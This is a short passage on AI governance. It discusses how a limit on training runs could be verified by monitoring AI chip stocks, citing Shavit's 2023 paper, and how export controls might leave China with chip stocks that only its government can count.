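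Such a limit would also need verification. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that inspectors could check for forbidden training runs by monitoring large stocks of AI chips. They would need to know where the chips are, which is easier while a handful of companies supply nearly all of them. Controls that push China to rely on its own factories could lead to a growing stock of chips that only the Chinese government can count.
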